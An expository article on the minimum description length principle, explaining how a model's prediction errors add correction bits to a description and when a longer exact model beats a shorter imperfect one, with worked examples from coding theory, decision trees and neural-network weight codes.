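# How prediction errors add to a model's description length

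## Prediction, probability and code length

Lossless compression encodes data in fewer bits while allowing a decoder to rebuild the original exactly. It works by exploiting regularity. For example, a file that repeats one phrase a thousand times can be stored as the phrase and a count. The minimum description length principle (MDL) uses compression to choose between models. It selects the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data, which includes the model itself and everything else needed to recover the data. Few models predict real data perfectly, so the description must also include corrections for the model's errors, and these corrections take up bits just as the model does. This also applies to machine learning, because the quantity that a language model minimises during training is, almost to the bit, the length of a compressed file.

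### From probabilities to bits

If a source emits the letters A, B, C and D, the code 00, 01, 10, 11 uses two bits for each letter, however often it occurs. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon gave a code that uses fewer bits on average when A makes up half of the letters, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each.

| Letter | Probability p | Codeword | Length in bits (= −log2 p) |
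|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

With this table, ABAC becomes 0100110, which is seven bits instead of the plain code's eight. Over a long message, the average is ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits per letter. The table is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder reading from the left can tell where each letter ends without separators.

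The match between length and −log2 p holds beyond this example because a prefix code limits how many codewords can be short. Once 0 stands for A, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of all binary strings. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a share 2^−L of the strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality). Probabilities must also sum to 1. So any set of probabilities gives a workable set of code lengths, −log2 p rounded up to whole bits, and any prefix code can be treated as a set of probabilities, 2^−L each. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, ranks this correspondence as the most important observation in the subject, and from there on treats code lengths and probabilities as the same thing. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their lengths in bits, −log2 p, add.

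A code can therefore shorten the descriptions of some data only by lengthening those of other data. Grünwald makes this precise with a counting argument. There are 2^n strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so any code fixed beforehand can shorten fewer than one string in 2^k by more than k bits. For a record of fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. A code designed after seeing the file can represent it by the single digit 1, but the code then contains the file, and the receiver still needs the code.

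### Arithmetic coding

Letter-by-letter codes are only ideal when the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For three equally likely letters, the ideal is log2 3 = 1.585 bits each. Mahoney (2000) calculates in *Neural Network Compression FAQ* that coding them singly takes 1.667 bits per letter and coding them in pairs takes 1.611. The waste is much greater when prediction is good. A character with probability 0.99 should take about 0.0145 bits, but a code that handles one character at a time needs at least one bit for it.

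Arithmetic coding gets round this by giving a single codeword to the entire message, so that rounding happens once. It needs a predictor, which supplies a probability for every possible next character, and a coder, which turns the probabilities into bits. Mahoney's example is the word "the":

1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into slices, one per character in alphabetical order, each as wide as the character's probability. The letter t has probability 0.1 and gets the slice from 0.70 to 0.80.
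2. The first character is t, so the encoder keeps that slice and drops the rest. The predictor now gives probabilities for the character after t. Here h has 0.2, and its share of the slice runs from 0.74 to 0.76.
3. After "th" the letter e has probability 0.3, which narrows the interval to 0.746–0.752.
4. The encoder outputs enough binary digits to pin down that last interval. Eight are enough: every binary fraction that begins .10111111 lies between about 0.7461 and 0.75.

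The final interval is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 wide, which is the probability of the whole word, and −log2 0.006 is 7.38 bits. The t accounts for 3.32 of those bits, the h for 2.32 and the e for 1.74.

The decoder runs the same predictor. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into the same slices, finds that the number falls in the slice for t, writes down t, feeds t to its copy of the predictor, and repeats the process. The encoder doesn't send the probabilities, because at each step the decoder has the same preceding text and can compute them itself. It sends only enough bits to cover the surprise, which is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually came next. Text that was predicted confidently and correctly therefore takes almost no bits.

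This only works if both copies of the predictor produce identical numbers. The predictor must also never give probability zero to something that then occurs, because the code length would be infinite. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the code length for a complete message at no more than 2 bits above −log2 p, however long the message is.

### The loss of a language model

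A language model is a predictor of exactly this kind. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it outputs a probability for each possible next token. Attach an arithmetic coder to it, and the compressed length of a text x1, …, xn is, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) writes it, approximately

−log2 p(x1) − log2 p(x2 | x1) − … − log2 p(xn | x1, …, xn−1).

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters to lower the average of these same terms, which is called the cross-entropy loss. Their sum over a text is the text's code length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that current training methods optimize for maximum compression, whether or not developers intend it. Training software usually takes natural logarithms, so the loss must be divided by 0.693 to convert it to bits. A loss of 2 per token is then about 2.89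 bits per token, and a text of 1,000 tokens compresses to about 2,885 bits, or 360 bytes.

Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump to 8.9% of their size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But the receiver cannot decode the file without Llama 2, so the loss measures only the bits needed by a receiver who already has the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the bits for the parameters should be counted too. When Delétang and colleagues added them, at two bytes per parameter, the figure rose to 1,408.9%, or about fourteen times the size of the original data.

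Turning a compressor back into a predictor is harder. Delétang and colleagues generated data with gzip by treating a symbol that adds k bits to its output as having probability 2^−k, but predictors built from compressors tend to be poor next to language models. Mazor and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. The conversion loses nothing if the compressor preserves dictionary order, as arithmetic coding does. Without that condition, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which most cryptographers believe in), there are data that an efficient compressor shrinks to the theoretical minimum while every efficient predictor does much worse. Good compression therefore guarantees good prediction only under an extra assumption, but counting a model's errors in bits relies only on the fact that good prediction guarantees good compression.

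### Entropy, and the excess for wrong probabilities

If the probabilities in use are the true ones, the average code length per symbol is

H(p) = −Σ p log2 p,

which Shannon named entropy. For the four letters above it is 1.75 bits. He proved that no lossless code can do better on average, and that codes for long enough blocks come as close to it as one likes. Entropy is at its highest when all outcomes are equally likely (2 bits for four letters) and falls to zero when only one outcome is possible. Shannon's own illustration of zero was a machine that computes the digits of π. No channel is necessary to send its output anywhere, because a second machine at the other end can compute the same digits.

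Now suppose the code rests on probabilities q while the data follow p. The average cost becomes the cross-entropy, −Σ p log2 q, and it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log2 (p/q).

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Using the plain two-bit code on Shannon's source amounts to assuming that all four letters are equally likely, and the KL divergence is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits per letter. Swapping the codewords of A and D, as if D were the common letter, raises the average to 2.5 bits and the divergence to 0.75. Wrongly favoring D therefore produces a longer message than treating all four letters as equally likely.

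Mazor and colleagues state that, for a language model with an arithmetic coder, the expected code length is at most the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence plus 2 bits. A better model can reduce the KL divergence, but the entropy is fixed, so an "exact" model means something slightly different for different data. An exact model makes no errors on deterministic data and gives the true probabilities for random data. Random data still takes bits to store under an exact model, such as one bit for every toss of a fair coin.

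Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural data, so its entropy can only be estimated. Mahoney reports that Shannon estimated the entropy of written English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy excludes the bits needed to agree on a code, because sender and receiver are assumed to have agreed on one beforehand. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the example of a source that can emit only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is an encyclopedia, because the receiver already has both and needs to know only which one was sent.

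The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it exactly and then stops. The program must contain everything the receiver needs, with nothing left to prior agreement. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly little more than a print statement containing the whole sequence. In the third, about four fifths of the digits are 0 and there is no other pattern. A code based on those proportions needs about 0.72 bits per digit, so the sequence can be described in about 7,200 bits plus a short decoding program.

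The Kolmogorov complexities of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in the other once a fixed-length interpreter is added. The constant is negligible for long data but can outweigh everything else for short data, which is a weakness of the measure. Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that expected Kolmogorov complexity equals entropy, the older measure, up to a term for describing the distribution itself.

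The main obstacle is that no program can compute the complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one could, a second program could use it to search all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity is at least N. This second program consists of the first one, a loop, and the number N, which takes about log2 N bits to write. For a large enough N, the second program is shorter than N bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than N bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

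It is easy to find an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, since any compressed file together with its decompressor is such a program. But the bound can be far above the true length. Mahoney gives the example of a gigabyte of zeros encrypted with the key "foobar". That description is complete except for the name of the cipher, yet no compression program he knew of could shorten the file by even one byte.

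### The two-part formula

MDL keeps the idea of charging for everything and gives up the search through all programs. One settles on a family of models for which the lengths are computable, such as polynomials or Markov chains, and picks the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M).

The model length, L(M), is the number of bits needed to state the model. The residual length, L(D|M), is the number of bits needed to recover the data D exactly, given the model. Their sum is the description length. A two-part code states the model first and then the data given the model. If the model gives probabilities, L(D|M) is −log2 of the probability it gives to the data, so everything above about surprise, entropy and KL divergence applies to this second term. Entropy leaves out the first term. In *Minimum Description Length Principle*, Roos presents the common unit as the key idea, since a model's complexity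 and its fit to the data can be added when both are measured in bits.

Grünwald's example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object, with the time each fall took. Writing out every number takes more space than writing the coefficients of a quadratic law, the heights, and the deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. A polynomial of higher degree makes the deviations smaller but the list of coefficients longer, and a straight line does the opposite. The total length is usually shortest somewhere in between. A description restricted to one family of models misses any regularity outside that family. Under models that use only digit frequencies, for instance, the digits of π look like pure noise, although a short program can print them.

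This theory developed over thirty years, beginning with Shannon's work in 1948. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently arrived at the idea of the shortest program, Solomonoff while seeking a theory of inductive inference and Kolmogorov while studying randomness. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, judged a classification by how concisely it encodes the attributes of the things classified, and wrote a program that classified things this way on a University of Sydney computer. According to Grünwald, Wallace had not heard of Kolmogorov complexity. Wallace and Boulton's approach became minimum message length, a Bayesian method related to MDL. Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, later defined an explanation as two strings, one for the theory and one for its fit to the data. Rissanen (1978),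 in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that minimises the description length of the observed sequence. Grünwald and Roos (2020), in *Minimum description length revisited*, credit Rissanen's paper with the name MDL and with the two-part code for models with adjustable parameters. Newer codes that send no parameters have partly replaced this two-part code.

### What errors add

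Shannon had already worked out how many bits it takes to correct errors in a noisy channel. He imagined a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong, and an observer who sees both ends and sends corrections over a second line. The corrections take about 81 bits a second, or 0.081 bits for each digit sent. This is more than one bit for each of the ten errors a second because the receiver has to learn where the errors are.

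If a model predicts a million binary digits and gets 1% of them wrong, scattered at random, recovering the exact digits requires storing the model and about 81,000 bits of corrections. These corrections count towards the total description length.

With L(M) held fixed, errors make the whole description longer, but they do not imply a longer model. The model that makes errors is often shorter because it leaves out rules for rare cases. A second model with enough extra rules to remove all 10,000 errors would have a larger L(M), but it would still give a shorter whole description if those rules took fewer than 81,000 bits. This condition gets easier to meet as the data grow.

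## When a longer exact model beats a shorter imperfect one

To weigh extra rules against the errors they remove, we need to know how long the corrections are, which depends on how the sender encodes them.

### The correction table

If a model predicts every binary symbol in a file but is sometimes wrong, the sender can still use it for lossless compression by adding a table of the places where it fails. The receiver runs the model and flips the symbols at those places to recover the original file. Marcus Hutter, who funds a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, uses this method in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* to defend the rule that entries must be lossless. A compressor can ignore misspellings and let the decompressor produce a corrected text, then use a table of errors to restore the misspellings. Any lossy compressor can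 be made lossless this way, but the table adds to the compressed length.

The simplest table lists the position of each error. Among 10,000 symbols, a position takes log2 10,000 = 13.3 bits, so 100 errors take 1,329 bits. This wastes bits because the list also encodes an order that the receiver doesn't need. There are C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to choose k positions out of n. If the sender and receiver agree on a numbering of these choices beforehand, the sender can transmit all the positions as one number of log2 C(n,k) bits. For 100 errors among 10,000 symbols, that is 803 bits.

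The receiver also has to know k, to tell which numbering applies. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, put the full length of the table at

log2(b + 1) + log2 C(n,k),

where b is the largest number of errors that can occur. For binary symbols b need not exceed n/2, since a model that errs more often than that improves if one reverses all its predictions. Stating k then adds 12 bits in the example, for a total of 816.

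For long files there is a simpler expression. Stirling's approximation for factorials turns log2 C(n,k) into roughly nH(k/n), where

H(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1−ε) log2(1−ε)

is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. In the example this gives 808 bits, close to the 816 of the full table. The same formula comes out if the model gives probability 1−ε to the symbol it predicts and ε to the other one, with ε set to k/n. Each error then costs −log2 ε bits and each correct prediction −log2(1−ε). At an error rate of 1%, an error costs 6.64 bits, and the 99 correct predictions that go with it cost another 1.44 bits between them. One error therefore adds about 8 bits to the file.

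With more than two symbols, the table must also give the correct symbol at each error. If all the alternatives are equally likely, this takes log2(m−1) bits per error for an alphabet of m symbols. For a file of bytes, that is about 8 bits, which roughly doubles the number of bits needed per error at the 1% rate. Quinlan and Rivest use fewer bits by coding the corrections in rounds. They mark the exceptions, then mark which exceptions don't belong to the most common alternative class, and so on until none remain.

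### The break-even size

Let M be an imperfect model with error rate ε, and let E be a longer model that makes no errors. Describing n symbols takes L(M) + nH(ε) bits with M and L(E) bits with E. The two are equal at the break-even size

n* = (L(E) − L(M)) / H(ε).

The exact model gives a shorter description than the imperfect one only when the data has more than n* symbols. For example, an imperfect model might take 2,000 bits and mispredict 1% of symbols, while an exact model takes 5,000 bits. The exact model is 3,000 bits longer but saves 0.0808 bits per symbol, so the two descriptions are equally long at about 37,000 symbols.

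| Symbols in the file (n) | 2,000-bit model plus corrections | 5,000-bit exact model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,081 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,808 | 5,000 |
| 37,000 | 4,989 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,079 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82,793 | 5,000 |

The break-even point moves by only about a hundred symbols if we count the bits for k and use log2 C(n,k) instead of its approximation. The totals diverge because the longer model includes the rule once, while the shorter one needs a correction every time the missing rule causes an error. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a paper on measuring information for learners with limited computing power, describes the same mechanism, in which patterns that repeat in the data can go into the model instead of being duplicated in the code for the data.

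The break-even size is sensitive to the error rate. With the same 3,000 extra bits:

| Error rate of the imperfect model | Cost of one error (bits) | Break-even size (symbols) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 6,400 |
| 1% | 8.1 | 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 11.4 | 263,000 |
| 0.01% | 14.7 | 2,040,000 |

Making errors ten times rarer cuts the table of errors to somewhat more than a tenth of its length, because each remaining error takes more bits to locate. Even so, a longer exact model needs far more data to make up for its extra length when the model it replaces is already good.

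For very large files, a longer model needs to improve predictions only slightly to make up for its extra length. A Hutter Prize contestant who adds 1,000 bytes of rules to a decompressor needs to save 8,000 bits over a billion characters, or eight millionths of a bit per character.

This argument assumes that the imperfect model is shorter, which is often but not always true. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represents the rules that people inferred in a reasoning task as programs and compares their lengths with that of the correct rule. When people had carried out only part of the rule, the programs were 32.3% shorter. When they had put a boundary in slightly the wrong place, the programs were 2.0% longer, a difference compatible with zero. A misplaced boundary therefore doesn't shorten the model, so the correct rule gives a shorter total description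 once the data contain a single case that the imperfect rule gets wrong.

### Models that give probabilities

The same trade applies to random data, where a model q with wrong probabilities costs the KL divergence on every symbol. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, state the trade per symbol as

min over q of [ L(q)/n + D(p‖q) ],

where D(p‖q) is the KL divergence between the true distribution p and the model. The first term is the model's length shared out over the data, and it shrinks as n grows. The second stays the same. With few data the minimum lies at a short, rough model, and with more data it moves to longer and more accurate ones.

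For two models of fixed length, the break-even size is the difference in length divided by the difference in KL divergence. The formula for the correction table is the special case where the divergence is H(ε) for the imperfect model and zero for the exact one. The comparison also works when neither model is exact, as long as the longer one is more accurate.

Models with adjustable parameters need one more step, because their length depends on how precisely the sender states each parameter. Suppose 60% of n coin flips came up heads, and the sender wants to transmit that proportion before coding the flips. The number of heads takes log2(n+1) bits, which is more precision than the receiver can use. Coding the flips with a slightly wrong proportion q costs about 3(q − 0.6)² extra bits per flip. If the sender rounds to a grid with steps of 1/√n, the rounding error is at most half a step, and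 the extra cost over all n flips is at most about 0.75 bits. A grid ten times finer would take 3.3 more bits to address and could save no more than those 0.75. The coarse grid has about √n points between 0 and 1, so naming one takes log2 √n = ½ log2 n bits. With k parameters the cost is

(k/2) log2 n,

up to a constant that doesn't depend on n.

A fair-coin model has no parameter to send, but on a coin with a true bias of 0.6 it uses 1 − H(0.6) = 0.029 extra bits per flip. Sending the bias takes about ½ log2 n bits for n flips, so it shortens the total description when 0.029n exceeds ½ log2 n, which happens at roughly 120 flips. At 50 flips, the fair-coin model uses about 1.5 extra bits and the parameter takes 2.8. At 1,000 flips, the figures are 29 and 5. The threshold is approximate because Grünwald and Roos give the parameter's length to within a constant of ½ log2 n, and one more bit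 would raise the threshold to about 160 flips. For a coin with a bias of 0.51, the fair-coin model uses a hundred times fewer extra bits per flip, so sending the bias doesn't shorten the description until about 25,000 flips.

Any fixed set of parameters that reduces the misfit per symbol will shorten the total description once n is large enough, because the savings grow with n while the bits needed to encode the parameters grow only with log2 n. But the number of parameters can rise steeply. A Markov chain of order k, which predicts each binary symbol from the k symbols before it, has 2^k parameters. At n = 10,000 each parameter takes 6.6 bits, so an order-3 chain needs 53 bits and an order-10 chain about 6,800. Going from order 9 to order 10 adds 3,400 bits, so the longer memory shortens the total description only if it saves more than 0.34 bits per symbol on average.

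Grünwald reports that, if one of these chains generates the data, two-part MDL selects it for every sample beyond some size n0, with probability 1. This holds for any code that gives the true chain a finite length and doesn't change with the sample size. The code still affects how large n0 is, so the guarantee is of little help with small samples. Grünwald also considers data for which no candidate is exact, such as noisy points on the curve y = e^x when only polynomials are available. As the points accumulate, MDL picks polynomials of higher and higher degree, which get closer to the curve but never equal it.

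The figure of (k/2) log2 n holds only under conditions that Sporring (2026) lists in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of how people correct software that outlines objects in images. The observations must be independent and come from one distribution in the model family, the family must be smooth and of fixed dimension, and the true parameters must lie away from the edge of their range. Sporring also warns that k is the number of dimensions the data can distinguish, which may differ from the number of parameters in a neural network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reaches a related result for neural networks. If a large region of parameter space gives nearly the same predictions, a sender can state the parameters less precisely, which shortens the model's code.

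### A patched model is an exact program

An imperfect model together with its corrections is already an exact model. The break-even calculation therefore supports only a qualified version of the claim that exact models beat imperfect ones once there is enough data.

To see this, take a program M that produces data D with some errors, and a table T of those errors. Write a program that contains M, T and a fixed set of instructions: run M, decode T, flip the symbols at the positions in T, print the result and stop. Its output is D, without errors. The instructions have some length c, which depends on the programming language but not on D. If M and T are in a form that shows where each of them ends, the complete program has length L(M) + L(T) + c. The Kolmogorov complexity K(D) cannot exceed the length of any program that outputs D, so

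K(D) ≤ L(M) + L(T) + c.

The shortest exact program is therefore never longer than any imperfect model plus its corrections, apart from the constant. It may itself be a patched program, made up of a short rule and a list of exceptions.

So a patched model is longer than another exact program, by more than small overheads, only if it contains waste. The waste may be in M, such as instructions that have no effect on the data. If M contains no waste, the waste must be in the table, which means the errors follow a pattern that takes fewer bits to state than the errors take to list. Suppose M cannot be shortened, and T cannot be shortened even given M. Then L(M) + L(T) exceeds K(D) by at most the number of bits needed to specify M given D, plus terms that grow no faster than the logarithm of the lengths.

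The leap-year rule "every fourth year" is short, and between 1801 and 2000 it makes only one error, the year 1900. Correcting one error among 200 years takes about 14 bits. The exact rule excludes years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400, and in Python this extra clause takes about 22 characters, or 176 bits. For those two centuries, the short rule plus its correction is therefore much shorter than the exact rule. Over 10,000 years, the short rule makes 75 errors, and listing them as if they had no pattern takes over 600 bits. The clause still takes 176 bits, and the exact rule becomes the shorter description after roughly 2,800 years. A short clause can replace the list because the errors all fall on century years. If the 75 years had been chosen at random, almost certainly no clause of that length could have replaced it.

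The earlier example assumed that an exact model of 5,000 bits exists. At 100,000 symbols, the 2,000-bit model makes 1,000 errors, and listing them takes about 8,070 bits. Running both models and comparing their outputs also finds every error, so given the imperfect model, the 5,000 bits of the exact model are enough to specify them all. Few sets of errors can be specified so briefly. There are about 2^8,070 ways to place the errors but fewer than 2^5,001 programs of up to 5,000 bits, so for errors placed at random, the chance that such an exact model exists is below one in 2^3,000. Its existence is therefore evidence that the errors have a pattern. If they come from irreducible noise, there is no such model, and the break-even formula does not apply.

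Patterns in errors can be hard to recognise. Hutter gives the example of typing mistakes that depend on the country, since some keyboards swap y and z. The type of typo probably correlates with the type of Wikipedia article. A compressor that found this correlation could predict some of the typos and shorten the list of errors, whereas one that treated typos as noise would have to list them all.

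### Where the imperfect model wins

With little data, even a perfect and fairly simple rule can be too long. Quinlan and Rivest show this with a table of 14 Saturday mornings, each described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and classified as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. The receiver has the weather but not the classifications, which take 14 bits to send directly.

A decision tree, which sorts the mornings by one attribute at a time, can classify all 14 correctly. It tests the outlook first, then humidity on sunny days and wind on rainy ones. The tree takes 18.17 bits. The table of exceptions is empty but takes another 5.59 bits, because the sender has to state that each of the tree's five end points has no exceptions. The total of 23.75 bits is well above the 14 bits needed to send the classifications without a tree.

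A tree with no questions labels every morning suitable and is wrong five times. Under Quinlan and Rivest's coding rules, the tree takes 2 bits and its exceptions take about 14, for a total of about 16. Adding a question about humidity lengthens the tree by 5 bits and shortens the exceptions by only 2. They conclude that no tree with questions gives a shorter total description here, and that the best guess for a new morning is "suitable", whatever the weather.

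They then consider repeating the data set c times, which makes the total the length of the tree plus c times the length of the exceptions. With three copies, the perfect tree takes about 35 bits and the bare classifications take 42. Copies contain no new evidence, so c expresses how far one trusts the examples to represent the whole problem. New mornings would favour the perfect tree in the same way only if it kept classifying them correctly.

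The comparison also depends on coding both the tree and the exceptions efficiently. An inefficient code for trees overstates the length of extra rules and leads to trees that are too small, while an inefficient code for exceptions leads to trees that are too large. Quinlan and Rivest suspected that an inefficient tree code had made the trees too small in some of their tests. On the Endgame data set, their method chose a tree with 15 end points, which misclassified 17.9% of the cases held back for testing. With c = 2 instead of 1, it chose a tree with 35 end points, and the error rate fell to 11.5%. They had no theoretical reason for preferring 2 to 1 and left the question open.

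Even in a large data set, an imperfect model can give the shorter total description if its errors are rare and the exact rule takes many bits to state. A spelling rule with three exceptions in a dictionary of 50,000 words needs about 60 bits of corrections, including the bits that state the number of exceptions. A rule that derived those exceptions from, say, the history of the words would have to fit into 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of text.

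Grünwald defends simple models as a strategy for small samples, without assuming that the world is simple. A complex process may have produced the data, but a small sample doesn't contain enough information to determine a complex model.

### The exact model that stores the data

For any data, a program that contains the data and prints it is an exact model with a residual length of zero. Hutter describes the extreme case as a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that outputs the contest file byte by byte from an empty archive. This entry would have a perfect score if only the archive counted. Counting the decompressor as well removes the advantage, since a model that stores the whole file must be at least as long as the file's compressed form.

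The break-even formula assumes that L(E) stays fixed while the data grow, so it doesn't apply to a program that stores the data. Such a program grows by one bit for every binary symbol, whereas a model with an error rate of 1% needs only 0.08 bits of corrections per symbol. In the worked example, copying the file is shortest up to about 2,200 symbols, the 2,000-bit model with its corrections is shortest from there to 37,000, and the 5,000-bit exact model is shortest after that. For the smallest files, the shortest description is therefore exact but contains no regularity that could be used to predict another symbol.

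Memorisation can also look like an ordinary model. A polynomial of degree n−1 can pass through any n points with different x-values, and a Markov chain of order n−1 can give probability 1 to any sequence of n symbols if its starting state contains all but the last of them. For the table of Saturday mornings, one could build a tree whose only test is the morning's number. Each of its 14 end points contains a single morning, so it makes no errors. Under Quinlan and Rivest's rules, this tree takes about 31 bits, more than twice as many as the classifications it reproduces would take on their own.

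The (k/2) log2 n formula can miss memorisation when used outside its conditions. Hutter notes that the binary digits of a single real number could contain the entire contest file. Counted as one parameter at n = 10^9, that number would add about 15 bits to the description length. But the formula allows each parameter only about ½ log2 n bits of precision, because it assumes that small changes in the parameter barely affect the predictions. Every digit of this number matters, so stating it takes as many bits as the file.

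## How the length of a model is priced

The comparisons so far counted one bit of the model and one bit of the residual equally. This makes sense for a file on a disk, where both take up the same space. In machine learning, however, the model term is usually a penalty added to the residual length, and developers choose how heavily to weight it. They also choose what it measures, and most measure the size of the model's parameters instead of their code length. Both choices affect which model scores best.

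### Equal weight for model bits and error bits

In the FAQ of the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, Hutter argues that the penalty must equal the model's full code length. If the penalty is half that length, a model that stores the data scores best, and if it is double, the best score goes to Solomonoff's universal distribution, which mixes the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight.

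Suppose the total is λL(M) + L(D|M), where λ is the weight given to each bit of the model, and a 2,000-bit model needs 8,000 bits of corrections to reproduce a file. A programmer can move the corrections into the model, which then has about 10,000 bits and needs no further corrections. At λ = 1, the total is about 10,000 before and after the move. At λ = ½, it falls from 9,000 to about 5,000. This happens even if the errors are pure noise, because each bit counts half as much inside the model as outside it.

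At λ = 2, moving bits from the model to the residual can lower the total. If the model is just a 500-bit interpreter for some programming language, and the residual is a program that contains the old model and its corrections, the total falls from 12,000 to about 11,000. The interpreter would be the same for any file, so the model now contains no information specific to this one. Solomonoff's distribution plays the same role among models that give probabilities. Its description has a fixed length, and the code length it gives to any data is at most a constant above the description length under the best model.

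At λ = 1, neither move changes the total by more than a fixed overhead. Equal weighting therefore removes the incentive to shift bits between the rule and the exceptions, but it also means we can't use the total to determine how much of a description belongs to each.

Both moves need a class of models that can contain arbitrary programs. Classes such as polynomials and low-order Markov chains are too restricted, and Hutter accepts other penalties for them. His own contest also departs from the plain total by counting the compressor as well as the decompressor. A hand-written word list that both programs use therefore adds two or three times its length to the score, which favours programs that learn the words from the file.

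Equal weight gives the shortest description by definition, but the shortest description isn't always the best predictor. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a learner that picks a yes-or-no classifier by minimising λL(M) plus the length of the error table. Suppose some classifier of finite length is wrong in a share ε of all cases. At λ = 1, in the worst case over data sources and description languages, the error rate of the learner's choice approaches

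1 − 2^(−H(ε)),

however many examples it sees. For ε = 10% this is 28%. At λ = ½ it is 48%, and as λ goes to zero it approaches 100%. The learner is certain to approach the best error rate only if λ grows with the number of examples m, for instance in proportion to √m. If λ grows as fast as m, the learner can end up no better than a coin toss.

This is compatible with Grünwald's guarantee that MDL eventually selects the true Markov chain, because the guarantee assumes that one of the candidates generated the data. Using an error table amounts to assuming that errors are equally likely on every input, and Zhu and Srebro's worst case includes sources where they aren't. It also doesn't refute Hutter's case against double pricing, because a yes-or-no classifier can't interpret a program in the residual, so a higher price can't move model bits there.

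Zhu and Srebro also report an earlier result on classifiers measured by program length. A learner that picks the shortest program with no training errors has the same limit, 1 − 2^(−H(ε)). This fits the calculation above, since a program can store its exceptions in about the same space as a separate table.

### Weight size and code length

Developers of neural networks seldom calculate a code length. Instead, they usually add a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies its signals. The penalty is λΣ|w| in L1 regularisation and λΣw² in L2 regularisation. L1 also drives many of the weights to zero.

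But a small number can contain a lot of information. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, take an example from older work on what networks can compute, in which a sequence of bits b1, b2, … is encoded as the single number Σ(2bi + 1)/4^i. The bits 1, 0, 1 give 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.86. A longer sequence adds more digits, but the sum always stays below 1. Under L1 or L2, a weight that encodes a million bits this way therefore gets a smaller penalty than a weight of exactly 1. Lan, Chemla and Katzir concede that ordinary training would probably never reach such a weight. The same flaw appears, in milder form, when training tunes a weight to many decimal places to fit accidents of the sample.

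A code length for weights has to count those digits. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. For the weight +2/5:

1. The sign is one bit, 1 for plus.
2. The numerator 2 is 10 in binary. Two 1s announce that two digits follow, and a 0 separates them from the digits, which gives 11010.
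3. The denominator 5 is 101 in binary, which gives 1110101 by the same rule.

The complete code is 1 11010 1110101, or 13 bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses the same code and contrasts the weight 0.1 with 0.02234, which is smaller but more complex. The code lengths below follow from the rule.

| Weight | As a fraction | Code length (bits) | L2 penalty (w²) |
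|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2/5 | 13 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 57 | 0.0005 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 | 16,129 |

L2 gives 0.02234 the smallest penalty in the table and 127 by far the largest, but the fraction code uses three times as many bits for 0.02234 as for 127.

The code for a whole network also covers its structure, giving the number of units and each unit's connections, bias (a constant input) and activation function, which turns the unit's input into its output. In the 2021 version, a linear function adds no bits, a rectifier or sigmoid takes 4 bits and a step function takes 8. Lan and colleagues set these lengths to match an intuitive idea of simplicity. Different settings would change the model lengths, just as a different programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity, and for small networks the change could matter.

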